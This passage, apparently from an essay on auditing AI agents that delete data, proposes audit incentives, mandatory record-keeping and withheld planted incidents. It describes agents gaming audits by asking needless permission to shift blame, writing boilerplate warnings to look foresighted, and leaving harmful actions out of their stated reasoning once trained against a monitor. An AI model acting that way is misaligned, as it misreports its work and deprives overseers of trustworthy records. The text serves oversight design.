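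An agent that constantly asks for permission can also shift blame to the operator without reducing risk. An operator asked "May I delete old_snapshots?" would have no reason to hesitate, but the approval would look good in the record. An agent could also be trained to write "this may destroy important data" before every deletion. It would appear to foresee every loss, but its warnings wouldn't help anyone tell dangerous deletions from harmless ones. An auditor can detect this by counting how often the agent writes the same warning before harmless deletions.

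### Rewarding the search

Three changes to the audit would reduce these incentives, though nobody has tested whether they would be enough.

An agent or developer that looks for a danger should never get a worse finding merely for looking, only for going ahead despite what it learned. An agent should get credit for a question only if the question includes the fact that matters, such as the presence of HOLD.txt in the invented case. A developer should get credit for a test only if it also took reasonable steps to fix what it found and told the people at risk. If the invented developer's incomplete fix earned it a 50% reduction in the remaining damages, testing would cost $120,000 instead of $170,000, and the value of d at which testing pays would fall from 85% to 60%. The reduction shouldn't come out of the victim's compensation, so regulators might do better to reduce fines or pay for some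 of the testing.

Before any harm occurs, someone other than the developer should decide which records the software must save. These should include the inputs, commands and snapshots that the audit needs. The software should save them automatically, whether or not a step looks risky, so that nobody can leave out the unfavorable ones. If required records are missing, the developer should have to show that those records would not have supported a finding against the developer. Even complete records will not include anything the agent never wrote down.

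Developers can fix what an audit finds by changing the agent's permissions, requiring a listing before each deletion, or training the agent on new tasks with a grader that sees only its actions. They should not use the auditor's reading of the agent's reasoning to reward or penalise the agent, or to choose between versions of it.

The auditor should also keep some planted incidents that the developer never sees. Rane points out that machine-learning competitions already withhold test data in this way, to distinguish models that have learned something from those that have only fitted the examples they were given. After each round of training, the auditor can run the agent on these incidents and measure the share of harmful actions that its reasoning doesn't mention. If that share rises, as it did in Google's run, a fall in findings of actual foresight isn't evidence that the agent has become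 more careful.
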